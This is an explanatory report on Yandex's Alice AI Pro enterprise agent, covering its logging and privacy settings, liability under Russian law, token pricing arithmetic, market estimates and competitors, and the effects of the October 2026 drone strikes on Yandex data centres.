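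The platform's general logs contain much less detail. A service called Audit Trails records what users do with AI Studio's components and when the moderation filter intervenes, but Yandex says the logs leave out users' requests. An investigator could learn that the filter had blocked something at 14:05, but not what the clerk had asked for. Alice AI Pro may keep a fuller record of its own.

Privacy is a reason to keep fewer records. According to Yandex AI Studio, the service has a mode in which it neither stores customers' data nor uses them for training, and customers can also switch off logging. A bank might use both options to keep its documents confidential, but it would then have to keep the agent's record on its own servers or do without one. If it kept a record, it would have to protect it carefully, since the record would contain extracts from the same documents.

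### Separate work space and no training

ServerNews reported that staff using Alice AI for Business can sign in to a separate workspace with their corporate accounts, and that the administrator controls access. This makes a client's contract less likely to end up in someone's private chat history. It does not separate two clients whose letters are in the same mailbox, so the agent could still mix up Alpha's and Beta's prices.

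Yandex bans training models on a company's data by default, which keeps the models from learning confidential text and reproducing it for another customer. The ban doesn't limit what the agent reads or whom it emails, and it may have exceptions. Yandex's July 2026 terms for SourceCraft prohibit training on customers' code without permission, but they allow Yandex to analyse requests to study faults and improve its algorithms. Those terms don't cover Alice AI Pro, so its customers would need to check whether their own terms contain a similar exception.

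### AI-SAFE 2.0 and AI-SPM

Yandex released two security products for AI systems in September 2026. One of them, AI-SAFE 2.0, is a method that anyone can use, developed by Yandex Cloud with SolidLab, a security company half-owned by Yandex. It lists the typical weaknesses of each part of an AI system, such as models, data and servers, and suggests a defence for each weakness. Companies can assess their own systems with a checklist based on the method. It covers tampering with training data, attacks through forged requests and access by outsiders, according to CNews' *Yandex B2B Tech представила решение класса AI‑SPM для защиты ИИ‑систем* (2026).

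AI-SPM (AI security posture management) applies these standards automatically. It inventories a company's AI systems and keeps checking them for dangerous settings, which would presumably include a connection open to anonymous users. This is useful because employees can create skills and connect services faster than a security department can review them by hand. Инк considers the tool especially valuable for teams without a specialist in AI risks.

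According to CNews, Maxim Dolginin, who works on security products at Cloud.ru, told Vedomosti that tools like AI-SPM don't themselves block most attacks, and that other tools have to inspect the requests and answers. Dolginin works for a competitor, but his description fits Yandex's own. A search for dangerous settings can show that an agent has too many rights, but not that a correctly configured agent is about to write to the wrong person. The launch announcement for AI-SPM doesn't mention Alice AI Pro, so it is unclear how much of the agent's activity the tool covers.

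### Who pays for a mistake?

Under Russian law, software cannot sign a contract or owe damages, so the responsibility falls on people and companies. If an authorised employee approves a contract that the agent drafted, the contract generally binds the employer, including any penalty clause the employee overlooked. Under Article 1068 of the Civil Code, a company must also compensate outsiders for harm that its employees cause at work. Less formal exchanges may carry little legal weight. When Yandex's consumer assistant began making telephone calls, Vedomosti noted that a conversation with it had no legal significance, but a company could not safely assume this about an email sent from its own address with a contract attached.

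The employer can try to recover the loss from the employee, but the Labour Code normally limits this to one month's average pay. The exceptions include deliberate damage and disclosure of legally protected secrets. A clerk who earns 90,000 roubles a month and carelessly approves a mistake that costs the employer 1.6 million would usually owe no more than 90,000. Atrepyev expects that employees' main value will lie in accepting risks and answering for the result, but the employer still bears most of the financial risk.

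Recovering the loss from Yandex would be difficult too. Yandex Cloud's general customer contract, in its August 2025 version, supplies the services "as is" and excludes liability for lost profits and indirect losses. It caps Yandex's liability for other losses at what the customer paid in the last billing period. The contract also requires the customer to reimburse Yandex if the customer's own clients or partners bring claims over the customer's use of the platform. Yandex's separate service guarantee for AI Studio compensates customers by 10 to 30% of the fee when the service is unavailable, but not when it gives a wrong answer.

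Yandex may have changed these terms since, and the terms for Alice AI Pro could differ. The newer SourceCraft terms suggest that Alice AI Pro's would not be much more generous. SourceCraft customers must check the generated code themselves, accept all the risks of using it and take sole responsibility to third parties.

In June, Alexander Krainov, Yandex's director for AI development, told a session at the St Petersburg economic forum that developers must keep users from trusting AI too much while people are still learning what it is, Vedomosti reported. A skill called "Financier" may encourage an accountant to trust it too much. In November, Vedomosti summed up an expert discussion of agents' mistakes by saying that looking for a single culprit is a dead end. That is a fair account of how such mistakes happen, since the model, the skill, the access rights and a hurried approval may all contribute,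 but under contracts like these the customer still bears most of the cost.

### Personal data

Russia's personal data law, 152-FZ, covers any information about an identifiable person, so it applies to CVs, payrolls and most customer databases. The company that decides why and how to use the data is the "operator". It needs a legal ground, such as the person's consent or a contract with them, and may use the data only for the stated purpose. It must also protect the data and store any it collects from Russian citizens in databases in Russia.

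Processing in Yandex's Russian data centres helps meet the last requirement, and Yandex publishes certificates of the platform's compliance with the law. The other duties stay with the customer. When an operator hands data to another company for processing, it needs a contract that sets out the purpose and the security measures, and it usually needs the person's consent. The operator also remains answerable to that person. Yandex Cloud's contract likewise makes the customer fully responsible for any personal data it processes through the service. Plugins run by outside companies may receive personal data too, which adds to the customer's work.

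The law also restricts decisions made only by a machine. If such a decision has legal consequences for someone or otherwise affects their rights, the operator generally needs that person's written consent. Assessing job candidates, one of the uses ServerNews listed in July, could fall under this rule. An agent can sort 80 CVs for a recruiter who then reads them, but if the recruiter approves 80 rejections in two minutes, a rejected candidate could argue that the agent made the decision.

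If the agent emails a payroll file to a supplier, the company may have to report a leak to Roskomnadzor, the data regulator, within 24 hours of discovering it, and submit the results of an internal investigation within 72 hours. Since May 2025 a repeated leak can cost a company up to 3% of its annual revenue. To meet the 72-hour deadline, the company has to find out which files the agent opened and where it sent them. If the company had switched off logging and kept no record of its own, its staff would have to piece this together from the mail server and the logs of every application the agent could reach.

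## What does it cost, who is it for and what does it compete with?

Companies buy Alice AI Pro by subscription, but the launch notice in CNews gives neither the price nor the amount of use it covers. If Yandex charged for the agent's work at AI Studio's public token rates, a busy employee's use would cost roughly 400 to 6,400 roubles a month, depending on which of three AI Studio models the agent ran on.

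The ready-made Alice AI for Business is easier to budget for at first because it has a three-month free trial. The launch notice for Alice AI Pro mentions no such trial. The first Alice AI for Business trials began on 8 September and end around 8 December 2026, so Yandex will soon learn how many of those companies will pay.

### One employee's monthly bill

AI Studio has separate rates for input, output, cached and tool tokens. Cached tokens are input that the platform has already processed and can reuse, such as the agent's standing instructions. Tool tokens are the rest of the text in the context when a built-in tool returns a result. The table shows Yandex Cloud's May 2026 rates in dollars per million tokens, excluding VAT.

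| Model | Input | Cached | Tool | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice AI LLM Flash | 0.82 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 1.64 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.10 | 1.07 | 1.07 | 6.56 |
| Alice AI LLM | 4.10 | 4.10 | 1.07 | 9.84 |

Suppose an employee gives the agent ten tasks a day for 20 working days a month, and each task takes eight calls to the model. The context is 4,000 tokens on the first call and grows by 1,000 with each later call, and the model writes 200 tokens per call. Over one task, the model reads 4,000 + 5,000 + ... + 11,000 = 60,000 tokens and writes 1,600. The month's 200 tasks therefore use 12 million input tokens and 320,000 output tokens.

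| Model | All input at the full rate | Reduced rate after the first call |
|---|---|---|
| Alice AI LLM Flash | $10.36 | $3.48 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | $51.28 | $17.31 |
| Alice AI LLM | $52.33 | $18.36 |

Russian customers pay in roubles, with VAT included. Yandex apparently counts a dollar as 100 roubles and adds 22% VAT, since multiplying the dollar rates by 122 gives round numbers, such as 500 roubles per million input tokens for Alice AI LLM. On that basis, the bills in the table range from about 420 to 6,400 roubles.

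A clerk on 90,000 roubles a month earns about 560 roubles an hour. The cheapest of these bills is less than one hour's pay, and the most expensive is more than eleven hours' pay. If the agent saved the clerk two hours a week, that time would be worth about 4,500 roubles over the same 20 days, which covers the three discounted bills but not the two highest. The launch notice doesn't say whether the subscription includes these tokens or they are charged separately.

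Some tools cost extra. A web search in every task would add $1.50 a month and a search of the company's files about 50 cents. Calls through MCP are free, but the owners of Kontur.Focus and amoCRM charge customers directly for their services.

### Why the bill is hard to predict

With an ordinary chatbot, each message leads to one call to the model, so a company can estimate the bill from the number of messages and their usual length. An agent decides how many calls to make. If the context starts at *S* tokens and grows by *g* with each call, then over *n* calls the model reads:

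input tokens = *nS* + *gn*(*n* − 1)/2

The second term grows with the square of the number of calls. In the example, eight calls use 60,000 tokens and sixteen use 184,000, so doubling the number of calls roughly triples the cost. The same request may take more calls on one day than on another, and the employee may notice only that the answer took longer.

Caching helps because an agent repeatedly sends nearly the same text. In the eight-call task, 49,000 of the 60,000 input tokens repeat text the model has already processed. The platform can store its intermediate results for that text and compute only what is new. When Yandex announced the lower rates in March, it estimated that they could cut the cost of agents to a quarter or less in some cases, CNews reported. The saving in this example is about two-thirds.

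Customers can't count on the discount, however. Yandex applies caching automatically where it can but doesn't guarantee it, and the tool rate covers only results from AI Studio's built-in tools, not from a company's own functions. With Alice AI LLM, a cached token costs as much as a new one, while an uncached token after a tool call costs about a quarter as much. The employee's monthly bill for that model is therefore about $48 if the platform counts the repeated text as cached, or $18 if it counts the text as tool tokens.

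Mikhail Lobotsky of Cloud.ru told Kommersant on 30 November that businesses will want to pay for results. A call centre, for instance, could pay a fixed sum for every enquiry the AI closes without an operator. The cost of a more complex task is harder to forecast because the agent chooses its own steps.

Yandex charges by the token, so the customer bears the risk that the agent fails. Yandex doesn't charge for a request that fails because of an internal server error, but the customer pays the same for a comparison of suppliers whether or not it is correct. At DeepSeek's full rate, a task in the example costs 26 cents. If the agent gets half of the tasks right, each success costs 51 cents, and a provider that charged only for successes would have to charge more than that.

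Payment for results also works only if both sides can recognise the result. They can treat an enquiry as closed if the caller doesn't ring back, but a purchase of 20 laptops may look successful until somebody notices that the contract has the wrong penalty clause. Payment for results therefore seems likely to spread first in call centres and other places that already count what they do, and an agent meant for every department would be among the last products to adopt it.

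### The cost of adoption

Tokens are only part of the expense. The consulting company Axenix, with expert support from Moscow State University, estimated in November 2025 what companies may spend on introducing AI agents over three years, including both capital and running costs. CNews' *Axenix проанализировала изменения организационной модели бизнеса при внедрении ИИ-агентов* (2025) gives these figures:

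| Type of company | Cost over three years, roubles |
|---|---|
| Small | 5–15 million |
| Medium-sized | 30–60 million |
| Large | 200–300 million |
| Corporation | More than 950 million |

A company with 100 employees like the one in the example would spend between 1.5 million and 23 million roubles on tokens over three years. That could be a small part of Axenix's total for a medium-sized firm or a large one.

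Axenix expects companies to save 15 to 40%, depending on the industry. It expects the largest gains in finance, with processes 25 to 45% faster, 15 to 30% fewer errors and 10 to 35% less spent on pay. CNews reports that the study includes a method for calculating such effects, but doesn't describe it or say what the 15 to 40% is a share of. The base matters a great deal. A medium-sized firm that spends 45 million roubles over three years needs to save 15 million a year to break even. Saving 15% of an annual office payroll of 100 million roubles would be just enough, while saving 15% of a billion roubles in total annual costs would be ten times what the firm needs.

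It is also unclear whether companies have spent this money yet. Vedomosti's *Расходы бизнеса на внедрение ИИ составили от 5 млн до 950 млн* (2026) presents the sums as spending over the past three years. CNews writes that companies "may" spend them, which is more plausible because few Russian firms can have been running agents since 2022.

Axenix has a commercial interest in the subject. It became a strategic partner of Yandex B2B Tech in June 2026 and manages projects that use AI Studio, according to CNews' *«Яндекс» и Axenix договорились развивать проекты в области ИИ для бизнеса* (2026). The study came out seven months earlier, but as a consultancy, Axenix already stood to gain from such projects.

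Cloud.ru and the Higher School of Economics (HSE), a Moscow university, estimated much lower costs. RB.RU's *Компании в России в среднем вкладывают в ИИ-агентов 10-50 млн ₽* reports that large companies invest 10 to 50 million roubles on average, and the biggest technology companies hundreds of millions. These sums include servers, software, integration, cloud services and specialists' pay, so a narrower list of costs doesn't explain the gap. The estimates may cover different periods, or Cloud.ru may have counted single projects while Axenix counted everything a company does with agents. Axenix's later figure for finance supports these explanations. CNews' *Исследование Axenix* (2026) reports that a first pilot project costs 50 to 100 million roubles, excluding investment in the platform itself, and a large company could easily run three such pilots in three years.

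*Maturity model and success factors for the implementation of AI agents* (Lobotskiy, Komarov and Zaramenskikh, 2026) gives payback times from the same research. Simple automation and ready-made products can pay for themselves in under 12 months, projects that need customisation and integration take 12 to 24 months, and large platforms take longer. RB.RU mentions cases of five to seven years. By these figures, a ready-made agent such as Alice AI Pro would probably pay for itself sooner than a platform built from scratch, unless the customer has to spend a year connecting it to old accounting software.

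The payback times are probably optimistic. The survey behind the paper covered 106 managers and IT specialists, all from companies that already used an agent regularly, so it left out firms that had given up on agents. Even among these companies, fewer than a third had a clear budget for agents. Almost a third had to cancel 5 to 10% of their agents' actions by hand, and it is easy to leave that staff time out of a payback calculation.

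### Who is it for?

Yandex is aiming mainly at large businesses but sells subscriptions to anyone. Artur Samigullin told Инк that developers can already spend as little as one rouble on AI Studio and then leave, and that the Pro version would be just as open. A small firm would still have to choose a model, connect its applications and monitor its spending, so the ready-made assistant suits most small firms better.

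Large companies are a natural market for a finished product. In a survey of 150 technical directors by the consultancy Yakov and Partners and Yandex, 78% said their companies used ready-made AI solutions from outside suppliers, and only 17% developed their own. The same survey, as reported in AK&M's *The share of large Russian companies using generative AI has exceeded 70%* (2026), found that about 90% of the banks used AI on their own servers. Yandex named banks first among its intended customers, but Alice AI Pro launched only in the cloud, so it will probably sell to few of them before the on-premises version arrives. Across all industries, 40% of companies used the cloud and another 29% combined it with their own servers, so Yandex can approach plenty of retailers and manufacturers in the meantime.

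Large Russian companies have started to cut spending, and only 17% are still actively developing their IT, according to CNews' *Axenix* (2026). State support could make up for some of this. In November the digital development minister, Maksut Shadaev, spoke of tax deductions for small businesses and subsidies of up to 80% of the cost of AI projects in industry, CNews reported. He presented these measures as a way to create demand for "sovereign" Russian models, so an agent that runs on DeepSeek might not qualify.

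### The competition

For Russian banks, the nearest equivalent is Sber's GigaChat Enterprise. Инк's comparison describes it as a product for regulated industries that can run on the customer's servers, in the cloud or across both. Sber therefore already offers what Yandex has promised for the end of the year. But Sber is also Russia's largest bank, and other banks may not want to depend on a competitor for software that reads their contracts, even if it runs on their own servers. Yandex has the advantage with smaller customers. Инк lists Yandex plugins for stock control, customer management, accounting and checks on business partners, and found nothing comparable for small firms in GigaChat Enterprise.

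Microsoft's Copilot Cowork also resembles Alice AI Pro in that both companies sell their agents to organisations that already keep their mail and files with them. Cowork is part of Microsoft 365, runs in Microsoft's cloud and, according to Инк, needs no separate subscription. It is hardly a competitor in Russia, because Microsoft suspended new sales there in March 2022 and began to cut Russian companies off from its cloud products two years later. A Russian company that wants an agent inside its office suite is left with domestic suppliers, which probably helps Yandex more than any single feature of the product.

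Инк gives no prices for either rival, and list prices would be a poor guide to what each agent costs to use, because two suppliers can charge the same per token while one agent takes eight steps to do a task and the other takes sixteen. A buyer would have to give both agents the same 50 tasks, then compare the bills and the number of tasks done properly.

Large customers can also build their own agents. Axenix estimates that Russian financial companies will spend 3.6 to 6.7 billion roubles on agents from outside suppliers in 2026 and about twice as much on developing them in-house. The estimate excludes Sber's spending on its own platform. Yandex also earns money from in-house development if a bank's programmers use AI Studio, but a bank whose team is already building agents has less reason to buy a universal one.

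### More tokens, little more money

Grigory Atrepyev of Yandex Cloud told Vedomosti that token use in Russia had grown hundreds of times without a comparable rise in revenue. AI Studio's traffic also grew faster than its revenue, reaching 18 times the previous year's level while recurring revenue reached only 1.8 times, so Yandex apparently earned about a tenth as much per token.

Atrepyev attributes this to models getting cheaper faster than hardware gets more expensive. The price lists partly support this. Alice AI LLM Flash, released in May, costs a fifth as much as Alice AI LLM for input and a sixth as much for output. The output price of Alice AI LLM fell by 41% after December, when Yandex Cloud's *Yandex AI Studio pricing policy* (2025) listed it at $16.67 per million tokens. But the price of YandexGPT Pro 5.1 almost doubled when a 50% discount ended.

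Customers have also moved towards small models. Danila Yegorov of the research agency AIANA told Коммерсантъ that light models handle 63% of all requests worldwide. Yandex also offers new AI Studio users who build AI into their products up to $12,000 in credits, followed by discounts of up to 70%, according to Yandex Cloud's *Yandex AI Studio Boost*.

Agents widen the gap further because they use so many tokens at the lowest rates. An employee who asks a chatbot on Alice AI LLM ten questions a day, with 1,000 tokens in each question and 300 in each answer, uses 260,000 tokens a month, for a bill of $1.41. If the employee switches to an agent on Flash and gives it the 200 tasks from the earlier example, monthly use rises to 12.3 million tokens and the discounted bill to $3.48. Token use is then 47 times as high, and revenue about two and a half times. Together, about 8,000 such employees would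 use as many tokens a month as all of AI Studio's API customers did in an average month of early 2026.

A subscription makes sense for Yandex in these conditions because it brings in a fixed sum even when token prices fall. Yandex can also sell it to the many companies that have tried AI without going much further. The Russian consultancy Strategy Partners found in *Корпоративный ИИ в России* (2026) that 97% of companies were introducing AI but fewer than 15% had it in full operation.

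### How large is the market?

According to Atrepyev, Yandex values the Russian corporate AI market at about 36 billion roubles, puts its own share at about 10%, and wants about half of the market within five years. Its current share would be worth about 3.6 billion roubles, which fits Yandex's other published figures. AI Studio earned 2 billion roubles in 2025 and was growing at about 1.8 times a year by June.

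The size of the market is more doubtful. Atrepyev puts generative AI, the segment that includes agents, at about a quarter of the total and expects it to be worth more than 8 billion roubles in 2026. Strategy Partners estimated generative AI at 58 billion, up from 13 billion a year earlier. Axenix counted 12 billion in 2025 for banks and insurers alone. Yandex presumably uses a narrower definition, since its description of the segment covers tokens, tools for building agents and finished products, and may leave out what companies spend on their own developers and servers. A smaller market also makes Yandex's share look larger. AI Studio's entire revenue for 2025 would be about 3% of the 58 billion.

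The estimates agree more closely on growth. A study by the audit group FinExpertiza, reported by CNews, found that Russian companies and state bodies increased their spending on AI by 95% in 2025. Atrepyev expects the generative segment to double every year until 2030, which would take it from 8 billion roubles to 128 billion. Half of that, 64 billion, is a third more than Yandex B2B Tech's total revenue in 2025, and Yandex would have to earn it while token prices keep falling.

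## What did the October 2026 drone strikes mean for its users?

Alice AI Pro went on sale in Russia on 24 September 2026, and drones began hitting Yandex's data centres on 8 October. The disruption spread to AI Studio, the platform the agent runs on, so customers very probably lost access to the agent for a time, perhaps for several days. This is an inference, because neither Yandex's statements nor press reports on the outages mention Alice AI Pro.

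The first strike, on 8 October, started a fire at Yandex's data centre in Sasovo, south-east of Moscow, and shut down the whole site. On 9 October drones disabled several modules of the data centre in Kaluga, and on 11 October the one in Vladimir shut down completely. Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, described the strikes as a response to Russian attacks on Ukrainian data centres, according to Cybernews' *Drone attack takes another Yandex data center offline* (2026). The Free Press Journal, citing Reuters, wrote that Russia had been striking such targets for the previous month. ServerNews reported that Russia's digital development minister, Maksut Shadaev, called the attack on Yandex unprecedented.

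### From the agent down to the building

The agent runs in AI Studio, a platform in Yandex Cloud, whose servers are in a handful of buildings. When an employee types a request, the platform passes it to a language model on one of those servers. The task also needs the cloud's network to carry the text and its storage to supply the files, so a fault in either can stop the work even if the model is running normally.

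Cloud companies limit such faults by dividing their servers into availability zones. Each zone normally has its own power, cooling and network connections, so a fire or a power cut should disable only one. A company that runs its own program in the cloud can keep a copy in a second zone and switch to it if the first fails. Yandex presumably decides which zones to use for a ready-made service such as Alice AI Pro.

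Zones protect well against accidents, which rarely coincide. If each of two zones independently had a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing in a given week, both would fail together about once in a million weeks. This calculation doesn't apply to an attacker, who can target both zones deliberately. Yandex had also put its newest zone near its existing data centre in the Vladimir region, with a delay of less than a millisecond between them, according to Yandex Cloud's *Infrastructure updates*. The short distance suits banks that need fast transactions, but it leaves both sites within reach of the same attack.

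The remaining zones also have to take over the work of those that fail. If *N* equal zones each use a share *u* of their capacity and *k* of them fail, the load on each survivor is:

load = *u* × *N* / (*N* − *k*)

If four zones each run at 60% of capacity, losing one raises the load on the others to 80%. Losing two raises it to 120%, so the operator has to switch something off. Yandex has not published its real loads. SecurityLab's *Где находятся дата-центры Яндекса и что известно об их мощности* (2026) points out that Yandex's buildings and cloud zones don't match one to one, so it is also unclear how many zones the strikes disabled.

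Yandex's advice to customers changed as the damage spread. After the first strike, Yandex reported power problems in one zone, ru-central1-b, and recommended moving some services elsewhere, according to The Kyiv Independent's *Russia's largest Yandex data center reportedly hit in drone attack*. Cybernews reported that after the third strike, Yandex called its remaining resources unstable, declared an emergency mode and told customers to use any other recovery plan they had.

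### Which services failed

The longest list of disruptions comes from Ukraine. UNN's *Russia reports a major Yandex Cloud outage following an attack* (2026) counts more than 80 affected services and infrastructure components after the third strike. Yandex Cloud has just over 75 services in all, so the list covers much of the platform as well as some consumer products. These are the entries that matter most to an office agent:

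| Service | What the agent needs it for | Recovery |
|---|---|---|
| AI Studio | Running the model and its tools | Most AI development services working by 15 October |
| YandexGPT API | Sending requests to Yandex's own models | Probably the same |
| Object Storage | Keeping files in the cloud | 90.47% of the platform's stored data accessible by 23 October |
| Tracker and Wiki | Creating tasks and looking up company rules | Main functions of Yandex 360 back a few days before 23 October |

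UNN cautioned that the length of the disruptions and their direct link to the attack still needed independent confirmation. The Free Press Journal gives a similar list of disrupted services, taken from Kyiv Post, that includes the Alice voice assistant. That assistant is the consumer product, so its failure doesn't show that the office agent failed too.

On 15 October, the Russian technology site iXBT reported that most of Yandex Cloud's services for AI development were working again after a failure, so the main interruption lasted at most about a week. It may have been shorter. The Kyiv Independent reported that public monitoring sites showed no widespread outage of Yandex's main consumer services after the first strike, and UNN's list dates from the third strike. If AI Studio failed only after the third strike, most of it was back within four days.

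Even a short outage can cause trouble if it interrupts a task. In the laptop purchase, AI Studio might stop after the agent has prepared the advance payment to Beta but before it has recorded the step. When the platform returns, the agent could prepare the payment again. Yandex has not said how Alice AI Pro resumes interrupted work, so an employee would be wise to check the bank before restarting the task.

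The agent could also have lost its connections to some programs outside Yandex. *Yandex Suspends 2026 Guidance After Data Centers Come Under Fire* (The Moscow Times, 2026) reports that the strikes affected government agencies and private firms whose products use Yandex's infrastructure. An outside program that the agent reaches through a plugin may run in Yandex Cloud, and a customer may not know this until the program and the agent stop working at the same time.

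### How the services came back

On 9 October, before the Vladimir strike, Yandex said it was very hard to give a date for restoring the equipment at Sasovo and Kaluga, Коммерсантъ reported. Yandex restored services mostly by moving them. The digital development ministry helped it find reserve sites, and Yandex arranged for three other cloud companies, Selectel, K2Cloud and VK Cloud, to host affected customers' data and services.

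A new Yandex location began operating on 23 October. By then, customers could use AI Studio's tools and create virtual machines and databases, according to ПРАЙМ's *"Яндекс" восстановил доступ к 90% хранившихся данных клиентов Yandex Cloud* (2026). Yandex was still restoring other cloud services. In its third-quarter results on 29 October, Yandex said the key functions of all its services were available and engineers were working on the rest, according to Meduza's *Yandex withdraws annual revenue forecast after Ukrainian strikes on data centers* (2026). By 10 November, it had told the news agency RIA Novosti that all services were working again.

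Experts consulted by Kommersant in October expected that replacing the damaged equipment would take about six months, until about April 2027. CNews reported that Yandex put its data centres under a new management company in early December and that their former head, Nikolai Ivanov, was to receive other duties. The cloud was working, but partly from new locations that Yandex does not disclose.

### The data that did not come back

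Yandex announced on 10 November that it had restored access to 97.16% of customers' cloud data. It could not recover the other 2.84% because the equipment was too badly damaged and the affected customers had no backups on the platform. Customers who had used Yandex's backup tools lost nothing, according to Meduza's *Yandex admits it cannot restore nearly 3% of customer data* (2026).

Meduza used Yandex Cloud's report for 2025 to estimate the loss at roughly 100,000 terabytes. EconoTimes' *Yandex Says 2.84% of Yandex Cloud Customer Data Is Unrecoverable* (2026) notes that Yandex didn't give the volume, the number of affected customers or how it calculated the percentages. The number of customers matters more than the average, because a 2.84% loss could mean that many companies lost a few old files or that a few companies lost everything.

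The figure covers Yandex Cloud. CNews reported that by mid-November Yandex had restored 99.55% of the data on Yandex Disk, where users of the office suite keep their files.

An agent can make missing data harder to notice. An employee who opens a folder may see that a file is gone, but an agent that searches the collection only gets passages from the files that remain. A company that lost files therefore needs to compare its collection with an older list before letting the agent use it.

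Yandex has since turned on backups by default for new virtual machines, though customers can decline them, according to ПРАЙМ's *"Яндекс" восстановил доступ более чем к 97% данных в Yandex Cloud* (2026). Machines created before the change may not have backups, so companies that use them would need to check. Yandex did not say whether it also keeps spare copies of the skills and search indexes that customers create in AI Studio.

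### What customers got back

Yandex cancelled charges for Yandex Cloud and Yandex 360 until the end of October, according to iXBT's *Yandex Cloud запустил новую площадку и восстановил доступ к 90,47% данных* (2026). The Czech site volny.centrum.cz (2026) reported that the free period for the cloud began on 8 October, the day of the first strike. The waiver should cover token charges in AI Studio, which is part of Yandex Cloud, but neither report mentions Alice AI Pro subscriptions.

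This was more generous than Yandex's service guarantee for AI Studio, which normally returns 10 to 30% of the fee, but it was still a small sum for each user. At the rates used earlier for an employee with ten tasks a day, the agent would have cost about 360 to 5,400 roubles over the 17 working days from 8 to 31 October, depending on the model and the discounts. A company that had to reconstruct even one lost contract could easily have spent more than it saved.

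### Computing power for new models

Yandex has three supercomputers for training AI models. Two of them, Chervonenkis and Lyapunov, were in Sasovo, and the third, Galushkin, was in Vladimir. According to test results cited by CNews, the two in Sasovo provided about two-thirds of the combined performance. After 11 October, all three were in buildings that had stopped operating.

Yandex announced on 26 October that the machines were undamaged and that it was setting them up at new sites. It gave no date for their return to service, and its statement is the only evidence of their condition. The machines would have been hard to replace because they use Nvidia A100 chips, which sanctions prevent Russia from importing legally, according to volny.centrum.cz.

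A rough calculation shows what a month without one of them means. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per active parameter for each token, three times as many as reading. For Alice AI Foundation LLM, with 3 billion active parameters and about 18 trillion training tokens, that makes:

6 × 3 billion × 18 trillion ≈ 3.2 × 10²³ operations

Chervonenkis has 1,592 of the chips, according to Yandex's *Supercomputers*, and each can perform up to 312 trillion suitable operations a second. If they averaged a quarter of that speed, the machine would need about 30 days. A month of downtime therefore costs Yandex roughly one training run of this size on Chervonenkis alone, before counting the many smaller experiments that precede such a run. (Yandex may have trained the model on other hardware.)

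The strikes may also have slowed training elsewhere. Valery Stromov, who heads Yandex's Alice and smart-device business, told Forbes in September that some servers answer users' requests by day and train models at night. With fewer servers, more of them would have to keep answering requests into the evening, leaving less capacity for training.

After the strikes, Yandex still published a test of AI reasoning on 27 October and announced its consumer agent on 13 November. Neither shows that training of large models had resumed, since a test needs little computing power and Yandex could have trained the agent's model before the strikes. Its English press releases mention no new language model between the strikes and mid-November, but five weeks is too short to infer a delay. The company said it would keep its development plans and that it did not need to raise capital spending in 2026 because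 it had already invested in reserve capacity.

The strikes' most likely effect on Alice AI Pro customers is a delay to the reasoning model that Yandex plans for its agents. Customers who run the agent on DeepSeek's models depend less on the supercomputers, because DeepSeek trains those models and Yandex only has to run them.

### Would a company's own servers have helped?

The on-premises version was probably not yet available in October. Had it been, its value would have depended on which parts a company kept at home:

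| Arrangement | If Yandex Cloud stops | If the company's own server room stops |
|---|---|---|
| Agent, model and files in Yandex Cloud | The agent stops and the files are out of reach | The agent keeps working |
| Agent and model in the cloud, files on the company's servers | The agent stops, but staff can open the files | The agent works without the files |
| Agent and model on the company's servers, mail and files in Yandex 360 | The agent works, but has little to read if Yandex 360 fails too | The agent stops, but staff can open the files |
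| Everything on the company's servers | The agent keeps working, apart from outside services | Everything stops |

The two middle rows are hybrid installations. Yandex has not explained how its hybrid version will divide the work, and a customer would need to know this before relying on it in an outage. A hybrid agent helps most if it can switch between a model in the cloud and one on the company's own server. The local model could be smaller and slower, since it would only need to handle urgent work for a few days.

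A company's server room is a far less likely target than a large data centre, but it usually has less protection against ordinary faults. It could also have lost power in the same attack. The Free Press Journal cites the regional governor as saying that the strikes on Vladimir damaged electrical substations and cut power to parts of the city.

A company doesn't need to run the agent itself just to protect its data. Customers with backups in Yandex Cloud kept all their data, and a second copy with another provider would also protect them if all of Yandex failed. The other provider's location matters, though. CNews reported that a data centre belonging to VK, whose cloud took in some of Yandex's customers, was also attacked in October. Shadaev says more than 80% of Russia's data-centre capacity is in and around Moscow, and he wants companies to build more in the Urals and Eastern Siberia.

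Skills are easier to protect than the rest of the agent because they are ordinary written instructions. If the purchasing department keeps a copy outside the cloud, a clerk can follow it to compare the three offers, check the suppliers and fill in the contract by hand.
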